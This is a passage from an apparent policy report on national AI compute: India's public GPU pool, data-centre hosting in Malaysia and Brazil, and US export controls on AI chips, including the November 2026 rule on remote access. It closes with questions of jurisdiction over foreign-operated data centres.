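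GPUs stand idle while Indian companies complain of a shortage, because these companies want dependable capacity for years and the public pool suits them badly. In Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), founders describe waits of three to four months for GPUs, and an executive at the payments company Juspay says it cannot get enough. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a consultant who criticises a seven-day cap on leases and a research manager who says many of the pool's chips suit inference better than frontier training.

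In October 2026 officials responded by letting suppliers sell GPU time to customers worldwide at commercial rates. They also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs so that the government will buy five years of time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users. This moves the risk of weak demand from suppliers to the state. At the earlier average bid of 115 rupees an hour, running 10,000 GPUs continuously would cost about 1,000 crore rupees a year. That is as much as the mission's entire budget for 2026–27, so the government will need lower bids, fewer hours or more money.

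Public bodies in India are also setting up smaller facilities. IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026) describes a shared GPU service for Gujarat's state departments and selected start-ups. The national government has ordered a 1.1-exaflop machine for its own data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 8-bit operations, the machine has about as much computing power as 560 H100s.

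### Private and foreign projects in India

Private companies are planning far more capacity than the public pool has. AM Intelligence, from the founders of the renewable-energy firm Greenko, ordered 9,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips for a site in Hyderabad, according to Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, plans $8 bn capex* (2026). A Rubin is about eight times as fast as an H100, so this order, once delivered, would provide over 70,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice the public pool.

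The largest foreign project is Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, at more than twelve times the IndiaAI budget. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes three campuses, with a first phase due in 2028. In Jamnagar, on the west coast, Reliance will build a 168 MW data centre by mid-2028 and lease capacity to Meta (The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026)). The companies' joint statement says the data centre will serve Meta's global infrastructure, so Indian users have no special claim on it.

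India attracts such projects with tax breaks. The 2026–27 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until March 2047 on income from serving overseas customers from Indian data centres. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* explains that the foreign company must buy its data-centre services from an Indian operator on a government list. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual.

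If the foreign company and the Indian operator belong to the same group, the tax office will accept a profit of 15% on costs without a detailed audit, according to PIB, the government's press office. An operator with yearly costs of $100 million would then have a taxable profit of $15 million and pay just under $4 million in tax, at a corporate rate of about 25%. India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer* notes that Indian cloud providers do not qualify for the holiday. The government now wants Indian suppliers to sell GPU time abroad, but they will pay tax on those sales, while their foreign competitors in India will not.

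### Hosting foreign companies in Johor

The data-centre industry in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, grew because Singapore ran short of land and power for data centres. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and has approved only small amounts of capacity since 2022. Johor's capacity was about 10 MW in 2021, and by 2025 the state had several hundred megawatts in operation and several gigawatts planned, though only part of this is for AI chips.

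Microsoft, Oracle and ByteDance have built or rented capacity there. The US licence rule of November 2026 puts some demand from Chinese tenants at risk.

Power is the less restrictive of Johor's two physical limits. By mid-2025 Tenaga Nasional, the national electricity company, had agreed to supply data centres with about 6 gigawatts, roughly ten times what they were drawing. Full use would add more than a quarter to Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand of about 20 gigawatts. Developers often reserve more power than they need, so the eventual load will probably be smaller, but Tenaga still has to plan power stations and lines for it. A new tariff in July 2025 raised prices for the largest users, so data centres pay more of the cost of this infrastructure.

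In 2025 Malaysian officials reported that data centres in Johor and two other states had applied for 808 million litres of water a day, while water companies could supply 142 million. Johor's approval committee, set up in 2024, turned down almost 30% of applications in its first months. In November 2025 the state stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres because of their water use. The tiers are a crude filter because they measure protection against equipment failure, and a Tier 3 site with evaporative cooling can use a lot of water. A limit on litres per kilowatt-hour would work better.

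Malaysia gains construction work, electricity sales and a small number of permanent jobs. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an American-financed project in Africa in which $300 million paid for 31.3 MW of capacity and created about 100 direct jobs. At that rate, a gigawatt in Johor would employ about 3,200 people. Income-tax revenue is limited too, because Malaysia lets qualifying data-centre investors deduct up to the full cost of their investment from taxable income.

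Hosting foreign data centers has given Malaysia some computing capacity of its own. YTL, a Malaysian utilities group, runs Nvidia chips on its campus in Johor and launched ILMU, a Malay-language model, in August 2025. The government's 2026 budget set aside 2 billion ringgit, about $475 million, for a "sovereign AI cloud". At Epoch AI's standard cost per megawatt, that would pay for about 12 MW of capacity, a small fraction of what foreign tenants already use in Johor.

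Singapore rations data-centre capacity, so it can demand efficient buildings and low-carbon power from companies that want to be there. Thailand competes for the same tenants as the Malaysian state of Johor, with tax exemptions of up to eight years and a grid that has had spare generating capacity. Indonesia hosts overflow from Singapore on the island of Batam, and its large population also gives local companies a market. The Indonesian telecoms group Indosat sells GPU time through a subsidiary and helped develop Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian and regional languages.

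### Brazil's tax regime

Brazil has plenty of renewable electricity, and wind and solar farms in the north-east sometimes have to cut output because power lines cannot carry it all. Import duties and other federal taxes, however, make servers expensive. In September 2025 the government created a special regime, Redata, which suspended these taxes on data-centre equipment, with import duty suspended only for equipment that Brazilian manufacturers do not make. In return, a company had to meet four main conditions:

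- use only clean or renewable electricity
- consume no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour
- offer at least 10% of its capacity to the Brazilian market
- invest 2% of the value of the equipment in Brazilian research and development

The conditions were stricter than India's or Malaysia's, though they eased slightly in poorer regions. The water limit was the most demanding. Syed and colleagues put evaporative cooling at 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kilowatt-hour, at least 36 times the limit, so Redata effectively excluded it. The research condition was also valuable. It would bring in about $52 million from a 100 MW site with $2.6 billion of servers and networks, Epoch AI's standard cost. The 10% reserve is less generous than it looks, because the capacity is offered at market prices and so helps only those who can afford it.

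Redata was vulnerable because the government introduced its tax exemption by provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress turns it into law in time. The measure lapsed in February 2026, when a replacement bill had passed the lower house but not the Senate. A company that orders servers two years after it starts building cannot rely on an exemption that lasts a few months. The best-known project, a data centre for TikTok at the port of Pecém, was less exposed because it is in an export zone with its own tax breaks. Such zones favour sales abroad, so they do little for Brazilian users.

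### What a few thousand chips can do

Kazakhstan opened a national supercomputer, Alem.cloud, in Astana in July 2025. It uses Nvidia H200 chips, and the government rates it at 2 exaflops of 8-bit operations. That is the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s at their normal speed, or 500 if the figure uses the doubled rate Nvidia quotes for calculations that skip zeros. The lower count is more likely because suppliers usually advertise the doubled rate.

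Africa's best-known cluster is a private, regional project run by Cassava Technologies, a pan-African telecoms and data-centre company. In March 2025 Cassava announced that it would install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa and later 12,000 more there and in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It rents GPU time to companies, researchers and governments. A small state that rents from such a company avoids the fixed cost of its own data centre but depends on hardware in a neighbouring country.

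The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to finish three training jobs, running at a third of their peak speed. The smallest job is modelled on KazLLM, a Kazakh-language model that researchers at Nazarbayev University released in December 2024. They further trained Meta's Llama, with up to 70 billion parameters, on about 150 billion tokens.

| Training job | 500 H100-equivalents | 3,000 H100-equivalents | First phase of Stargate UAE |
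|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model, like KazLLM | 2 days | 9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Training Falcon 180B from scratch | 4 months | 3 weeks | 6 hours |
| A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10 years | 19 months | 1 week |

So a few hundred chips are enough to adapt an existing model to a national language, and a few thousand can train a respectable model from scratch. Neither number is enough to keep up with the frontier, because a model that takes 19 months to train would be out of date before it was finished.

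Serving users takes more chips than adapting a model. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one H100-equivalent for every 460 weekly users, including the chips it used for research. At that ratio, a country of 20 million people could serve about 1.4 million of them with 3,000 chips, or 230,000 with 500. Smaller models would let the same chips serve more people. A national cluster could run translation and document services for ministries, but most citizens would still use foreign chatbots.

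In November 2025, Kazakhstan reached a preliminary agreement to buy $2 billion of Nvidia chips, enough for about 77 MW at Epoch AI's standard cost for servers and networks. That would be more than a hundred times the capacity of Alem.cloud.

### Is the money well spent?

Critics of sovereign compute argue that it gives countries little independence. The Centre for Society and Policy describes India's GPUs as almost entirely imported and dependent on their makers' software. Rising Kashmir argues that the IndiaAI subsidy ends up with Nvidia and hinders the government's aim of producing an Indian GPU by 2029. This is somewhat overstated, since suppliers keep part of the money for power, buildings and staff, and some of the pool's chips come from AMD and Intel. But subsidised time on Nvidia chips does train Indian engineers on Nvidia's tools, and the makers of a future Indian chip would have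 to persuade those engineers to switch.

Another complaint is that chips crowd out better uses of public money. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper without government help, while data in India's many languages has to be deliberately collected. The mission's budget does look lopsided, with 2% going to its shared data platform, AIKosh, and 8.5% to training people in AI skills. A campaign to crowdsource Indian speech has gathered fewer than 80,000 usable samples, which suggests that a shortage of data seriously limits language models.

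Sahdev's point about falling prices is weaker than it appears because India mostly rents its chips, so the suppliers own the hardware as it ages. The plan to buy five years of compute time would make the point stronger. Spending on compute has also displaced little other spending so far. By February 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had received 3.9% of its five-year budget, which *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (Tarry Singh, 2026) attributes to a lack of procedures for paying model builders and other partners. Reallocating the budget from chips to data would achieve little until the ministry can spend what it is allocated.

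Syed and colleagues estimate the environmental cost of a cluster of 1,024 H100s in four countries, with evaporative cooling and an inefficient building:

| Country | Water, million litres a year | CO<sub>2</sub>, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

The same cluster in Sweden would emit 412 tonnes. Cooling equipment matters even more than location, because immersing the servers in insulating liquid would cut the cluster's water use in the UAE by 98%. Syed and colleagues conclude that poorer countries should prefer small language models to frontier training, and should publish their data centres' water use.

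These estimates are not a strong argument against public pools, which are small. Even if all of India's 38,231 GPUs ran constantly in such buildings, they would use about 0.9 billion litres a year, 0.6% of what Syed and colleagues say Indian data centres consumed in 2024. The objection is much stronger against hosting, where a single campus can draw a gigawatt from one region's grid and also use that region's water. In Visakhapatnam, residents have resisted Google's project because of its expected effect on the environment, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). They would live with those effects while customers elsewhere used much of the capacity.

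Supporters of local compute reply that foreign developers neglect smaller languages and that ministries need to process sensitive records at home. The language argument justifies paying for compute, but the chips can be in another country. G42 and its partners, for example, trained the Arabic model Jais in California. Public services are a better reason for local compute, because a hospital or tax office that keeps its data on domestic servers needs chips there too, though usually hundreds rather than tens of thousands. Government bodies are the largest group of IndiaAI project holders, and by August 2026 the mission's competitions had led public institutions to deploy 20 AI systems.

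Local capacity may also improve a government's bargaining position. By pooling demand, India got bids for H100s at 153 rupees (about $1.76) an hour before any subsidy. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States court Brazil and India with tailored technology partnerships, partly because partners that distrust American supply may look elsewhere. A state with its own programme can threaten this more credibly. But CNAS also wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and to offer other partners compute below that level. On those terms, India and Brazil could bargain for cheaper and more reliable access but would still not get frontier compute of their own.

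## How does the United States control compute built in other countries?

Officials in India and Brazil can bargain with American chip suppliers, but the suppliers need US government permission for many foreign sales. US export law covers nearly every advanced AI chip designed by Nvidia and its American competitors, wherever the chips are made and installed. The policy has changed at least five times since January 2025. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers renting chips out as well as shipping them.

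### How American law follows a chip

US officials rely on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to an item made abroad if American technology, software or equipment played a specified part in its production. Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, a Taiwanese contractor builds it into a server, and a Malaysian company installs the server in Johor. The chip may never enter the United States, so a law on goods leaving American territory would not apply. But the foreign direct product rule covers the chip because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the factories that make them use American machines and design software.

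The item must also be powerful enough. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The last test is where the chip is going and who will use it. In October 2022 the controls applied mainly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including the Gulf states and Kazakhstan. It also covered companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate.

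US export law continues to apply to chips after delivery. Moving a chip from one foreign country to another is a "re-export", and changing its user or use within the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if no American company takes part. BIS can put a company that breaks the rules on its Entity List, which cuts off legal access to controlled American goods. This threat is serious for a data-centre company that buys new chips every year, but weak for a company that needs only a single shipment.

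### What a licence can require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse a licence for chip exports, limit the quantity or attach conditions. Individual licences are normally confidential, so the best public guide to them is the scheme for foreign data centres that BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created. Under this scheme, an operator that passes a security review can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

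According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants may have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe. Companies with validated status file reports and accept on-site reviews by US officials. A government that hosts one of these companies' data centres therefore lets the United States inspect a site on its territory and influence which customers the site accepts, even after the hardware has shipped.

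### Country tiers and caps, 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case decisions with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost without limit.
- Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states, had a default cap of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
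- China and other countries under US arms embargoes would normally get nothing.

Companies could exceed the country cap if they met strict security standards. A company from a middle-tier country could have built up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. American hyperscalers had more freedom, but they could place no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country and had to keep at least half of it in the United States. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exemption for orders totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s.

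These limits would have ruled out the Abu Dhabi campus as planned. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is 40 times the default cap for a country and six times the highest limit for an approved local company.

The rule had no practical effect on those plans. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporters had 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply. In the week of that deadline, after protests from industry and foreign partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that in the meantime companies could not be sure which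 parts of the rule were still valid. The rescission also removed a separate export control on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

### The Gulf approvals of November 2025

Without general caps, the Trump administration negotiated with governments one at a time. In November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department announced approvals for G42 and Humain that came with three kinds of terms.

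The first was the limit of 35,000 Blackwell Ultra chips for each company. That is about 88,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country by default. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 a chip, each approval was worth about $1.4 billion. Microsoft's licences for the Emirates, issued that September, were much smaller. Microsoft said they covered the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, which is about 19,000 H100s by TPP.

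The department also imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its announcement did not specify them. G42 runs its American chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls on the machines and who may use them. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the terms are without seeing the licences or any reports the companies file.

Investment in the United States was the third element. According to the White House's summary of the May 2025 agreement, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Matching the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would take about $38 billion at Epoch AI's standard cost. But the promise is loosely worded. MGX and its partners agreed to buy Aligned, an existing American operator, and if such purchases count as investment, the Emirates could meet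 much of their commitment without adding any capacity. Saudi Arabia raised its general pledge to invest in the United States to almost $1 trillion during the same visit, but the Commerce Department did not list this as a condition of Humain's approval.

The United States had already won concessions on China from G42, which sold its Chinese investments and removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. This is probably the best evidence that access to chips can change a foreign company's behaviour, because G42 gave up existing business to get that access.

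Approving chips in small batches also let US officials see how G42 behaved before they allowed more. They lost some of this leverage when the July 2026 rule removed G42's need for individual licences, but the April 2027 expiry date gives them another chance to set terms.

### Selling older chips to China

The United States has also loosened its policy on direct sales to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for these licences with case-by-case review.

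The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed them.

Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Buyers must have security procedures that prevent unauthorised access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Testing also makes the fee easier to collect. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges a 25% import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan.

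Beijing's pressure on companies to buy domestic chips has limited the effect of the new policy.

In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The controls depend on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance needs a licence to acquire restricted chips, just as its parent in Beijing does. But a Chinese company could avoid this requirement by renting the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

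### The rule on rented chips

Renting chips was legal because BIS had concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. BIS reasoned that the customer received no hardware or controlled software. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The opinion predates modern AI, but it let Chinese developers train models on chips that they could not buy.

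The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended most of that freedom. A supplier that wants to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States now has to work through several questions:

1. **Who are the customers?** The rule concerns companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Suppliers must look into direct and indirect ownership.
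2. **What will they run?** Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show a user, are exempt.
3. **How much compute will they get?** The requirement applies above 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
4. **What does the supplier know?** It needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of such use at the time of the transaction. In export law this includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

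If a licence is required, BIS considers the application case by case. If a data centre starts serving large Chinese customers after the sale, its owner or operator must apply for a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule sets no minimum share of American content, so it still covers a controlled chip built into a foreign-made server.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley explains more exactly that BIS has narrowed its old position without abandoning it. The licence still covers the chips, and the rental contract matters as evidence of how they will be used. This leaves a large gap, because selling a chip within the United States is not an export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United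 States and use them from abroad.

### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. TPP is calculated with the number format that gives the highest result, and a B300 reaches roughly 60,000 with 4-bit operations, so about 200 B300s reach the threshold. They would fit in three of Nvidia's standard racks, and renting them costs about $14 million a year at late-October market prices. At that price, the $150 million Indonesian contract that Moonshot dropped would have rented about 11 times the threshold for a year.

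The threshold is far below what frontier training requires. Running at a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about three months to repeat the training of Falcon 180B and more than six years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold is less than half the yearly amount that the Diffusion Rule allowed ordinary buyers under its small-order exemption. A Chinese university or start-up can still rent enough compute to adapt an existing model, but any serious attempt to train a large model in a single foreign data centre needs a licence.

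The provision on linked data centres is meant to stop a developer from renting 700 H100s from each of many operators. According to Morrison Foerster, it counts sites as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only links are digital. It may not cover separate operators without such links, though their scattered sites would suit inference much better than training.

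This may be why SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI, thinks Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them overseas. But the scale would be hard to reach, because replacing the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese developers rented abroad in 2026 would take more than 1,300 unlinked sites, each just under the threshold.

The exemption for recommender systems may be easier to abuse. ByteDance needs many chips to select videos for TikTok, and the same chips can be used at night to train a language model. An operator could probably notice the training run, but it has little reason to look closely at a valuable customer unless it expects BIS to check.

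### The 90-day period

Data centres that were serving large Chinese customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. Shipments on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, if they meet certain conditions.

An operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS is less sure of its power over chips already in place. The owner may have bought them legally, when official guidance placed cloud rentals outside the export rules. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about the legal status of such earlier deployments could be challenged. The threat will still work on most operators, because they will need BIS's permission to replace their chips, which will be out of date within a few years.

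### Five more countries need licences

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in all five countries. The secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter reports on the shipments. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are required monthly.

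With the Diffusion Rule gone, the older country list from 2023 applies again. The requirements for some of the main states with AI projects are now:

| Destination | Is a US licence required for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| China | Yes. BIS considers the H200 and similar chips case by case and normally refuses faster ones |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Kazakhstan | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Not for government agencies and the companies on the approved list |
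| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil | Yes, except for companies with headquarters in the United States |
| India, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria | No, but the rule on Chinese customers still applies |

The licence exclusion for American companies puts local ones at a disadvantage. In Johor, Microsoft can bring in new Nvidia chips without a licence, while the Malaysian group YTL has to apply for one. Malaysia's "sovereign AI cloud" may also need one. BIS could approve these applications quickly, but a Malaysian ministry that wants compute soon now has a reason to rent it from an American hyperscaler, which would give the ministry less control.

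Host governments also have to help with enforcement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and possible consequences include import restrictions, a lower status in the export system and bans on individual companies. For Malaysia, which exports many electronic goods to the United States, import restrictions could cost more than losing some AI chips.

### Early effects

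Companies reacted before BIS had decided any licence applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans.

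SemiAnalysis estimated that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts issuing licences. The estimate also doesn't measure how much compute Chinese developers have lost, since those already renting chips can continue until February.

The way the rule was made added to the uncertainty. BIS issued its 132 pages without the usual advance notice and will take comments until January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls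 the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on restricted chips. Huang had returned to his post by early December. Rules written quickly and outside the responsible agency may need many corrections, so operators would be unwise to treat the details as settled.

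### A tax on building abroad

On 20 November 2026, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump said American companies that build data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". His reason was that "China will take all of them" (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). His only example was a company that wanted to build in Finland.

Trump gave no rate, start date or definition for the tax. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, reports that Trump had not yet told his own officials about the plan and that none of that day's White House releases set out a policy. Deutscher notes that it is unclear what the tax would cover, because cloud companies run AI chips and ordinary servers in the same buildings. Congress would also have to pass a new tax, though a president can make foreign projects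 more expensive through tariffs or slower licences.

Trump's proposal conflicts with the export rule. BIS exempted American companies from the new licence for five countries, presumably because it considers those companies less likely to let chips reach China. Four days after BIS released the rule, Trump proposed to penalise the same companies for building there. A tax on companies that build would apply to Google's project in Visakhapatnam, but it might not apply to Stargate UAE, where an Emirati company constructs the buildings. The threat is currently a weak basis for predicting investment, but it could make a company hesitate before committing billions of dollars to a foreign site.

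### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control the remote use of restricted chips. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not approved it by early December. The Act would give the November rule a stronger legal basis, because BIS could regulate rentals directly and would no longer need a shipment or a change of use to justify requiring a licence. It could also cover Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States.

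The MATCH Act, which Nanos and colleagues also expect to advance, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories. If they did, Huawei would have fewer chips to sell at home or abroad. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress block individual sales of AI chips to China, as it can with arms sales. A House committee approved it in January 2026, soon after the H200 decision.

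In early December 2026, according to The Washington Sun, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and waiting to learn whether Trump would accept them. Negotiators can drop such provisions late in the process, as they did in the previous year's bill with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips.

### Do strict controls preserve leverage or drive buyers to China?

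BIS's announcement of the November rule combines the aims of spreading American technology around the world and stopping others from using it against the United States. People who share both aims disagree about how freely to export.

Those who favour generous chip exports fear that a buyer refused by the United States will turn to Huawei. The buyer's engineers would learn Huawei's software, its orders would pay for better Chinese chips, and the United States would permanently lose its influence over the buyer's country. In this view, a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips is useful to the United States even if some tenants are Chinese. Parekh (2026) argues in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* that US officials deliberately left the Malaysian route open and had good reasons for it.

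Supporters of strict controls reply that the United States can set conditions on chip exports only while it is willing to refuse them. If G42 had expected to get its chips anyway, it would have had little reason to remove Huawei's equipment. Exported chips are also hard to recover, whereas an exporter can send more later.

For large buyers, the evidence from 2026 favours the strict side. Huawei made too few chips to equip a gigawatt site abroad, so a government that wanted a site that large had no Chinese alternative. The United States also directly discourages buying from Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them.

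The case for lenient licensing is stronger for small buyers. A ministry or university needs few enough chips for Huawei to supply them, and it may buy there to avoid a slow American licence process. The threshold for Chinese tenants exempts small rentals, but the new requirement for the five countries has no equally simple exemption for a local company that wants a modest cluster. Quick approval for small orders, like that in the Diffusion Rule, would remove much of the incentive to buy from Huawei at little risk, since 1,700 H100s cannot train a frontier model in a useful time.

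The argument that sales create dependence is weakest for China. Selling H200s can keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software only if their government lets them buy the chips. Chinese officials would probably have kept funding domestic chips even if American policy had been looser.

The United States keeps some leverage even after exporting large numbers of chips. Chips go out of date quickly, so the ability to refuse to sell the next generation stays valuable as long as no one else can supply those chips.

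Frequent rule changes may harm that position more than strict rules do. A Malaysian company that planned a large data centre in late 2024 would have faced a national cap in January 2025, no enforced cap from May and a new licence requirement in November 2026, possibly with its servers already on order. Such a buyer might reasonably pay more for a worse chip if it could count on delivery. Huawei cannot yet offer reliable delivery on a large scale, but it could by 2030 if its production grows as much as Epoch AI's optimistic case suggests. Buyers would then have a real alternative to American chips and the conditions attached to them.

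## Does hosting or owning a data centre give a state control of it?

American export rules are most effective before a chip reaches its data centre. Once the machines are running, the host state can claim legal authority over them because the building stands on its territory. If it relies on a foreign company to run the data centre, it shares that authority with the company's home state, which can give orders to its own companies.

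### What each government can compel

The host state's claim to control a data centre rests on the territorial principle of international law, which lets a state regulate conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. In practice, the host can tax the site, search it, seize equipment, stop the machines from leaving the country or order the electricity company to disconnect the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that a host may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

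Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The United States and China both require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it. A home state can also forbid its companies from serving a particular customer, usually through sanctions. The home state's officers cannot enter a building in Abu Dhabi or Johor without the host's permission, but they may not need to, because the company's engineers can carry out many orders remotely.

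A legal claim does not guarantee control, as a dispute over emails stored in Ireland shows. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's messages that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. The US government had a warrant and was dealing with an American company in its own courts, but it still needed more than four years and a new law before it could require Microsoft to produce the emails.

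The two governments' orders can also conflict. If Washington tells an American operator to cut off an Emirati ministry and Abu Dhabi tells it to keep serving the ministry, the operator has to disobey one of them, and will probably consider which can hurt it more. A hyperscaler with most of its revenue and staff in the United States would most likely obey Washington, while an Emirati operator would probably obey Abu Dhabi unless it needed more American chips.

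Some governments try to avoid this conflict by limiting who may operate sensitive sites. According to Tech Policy Press, the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, whose requirements for European ownership and location depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is. Countries with a weak domestic cloud industry would find this hard to copy, because doing so would exclude the companies best able to run a large AI site.

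### How often is the operator foreign?

Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's data-centre capacity is open to claims by the operator's home state. They asked an AI search tool the same question about national computing projects in each of 193 countries, searched further where it found nothing clear, and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

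| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
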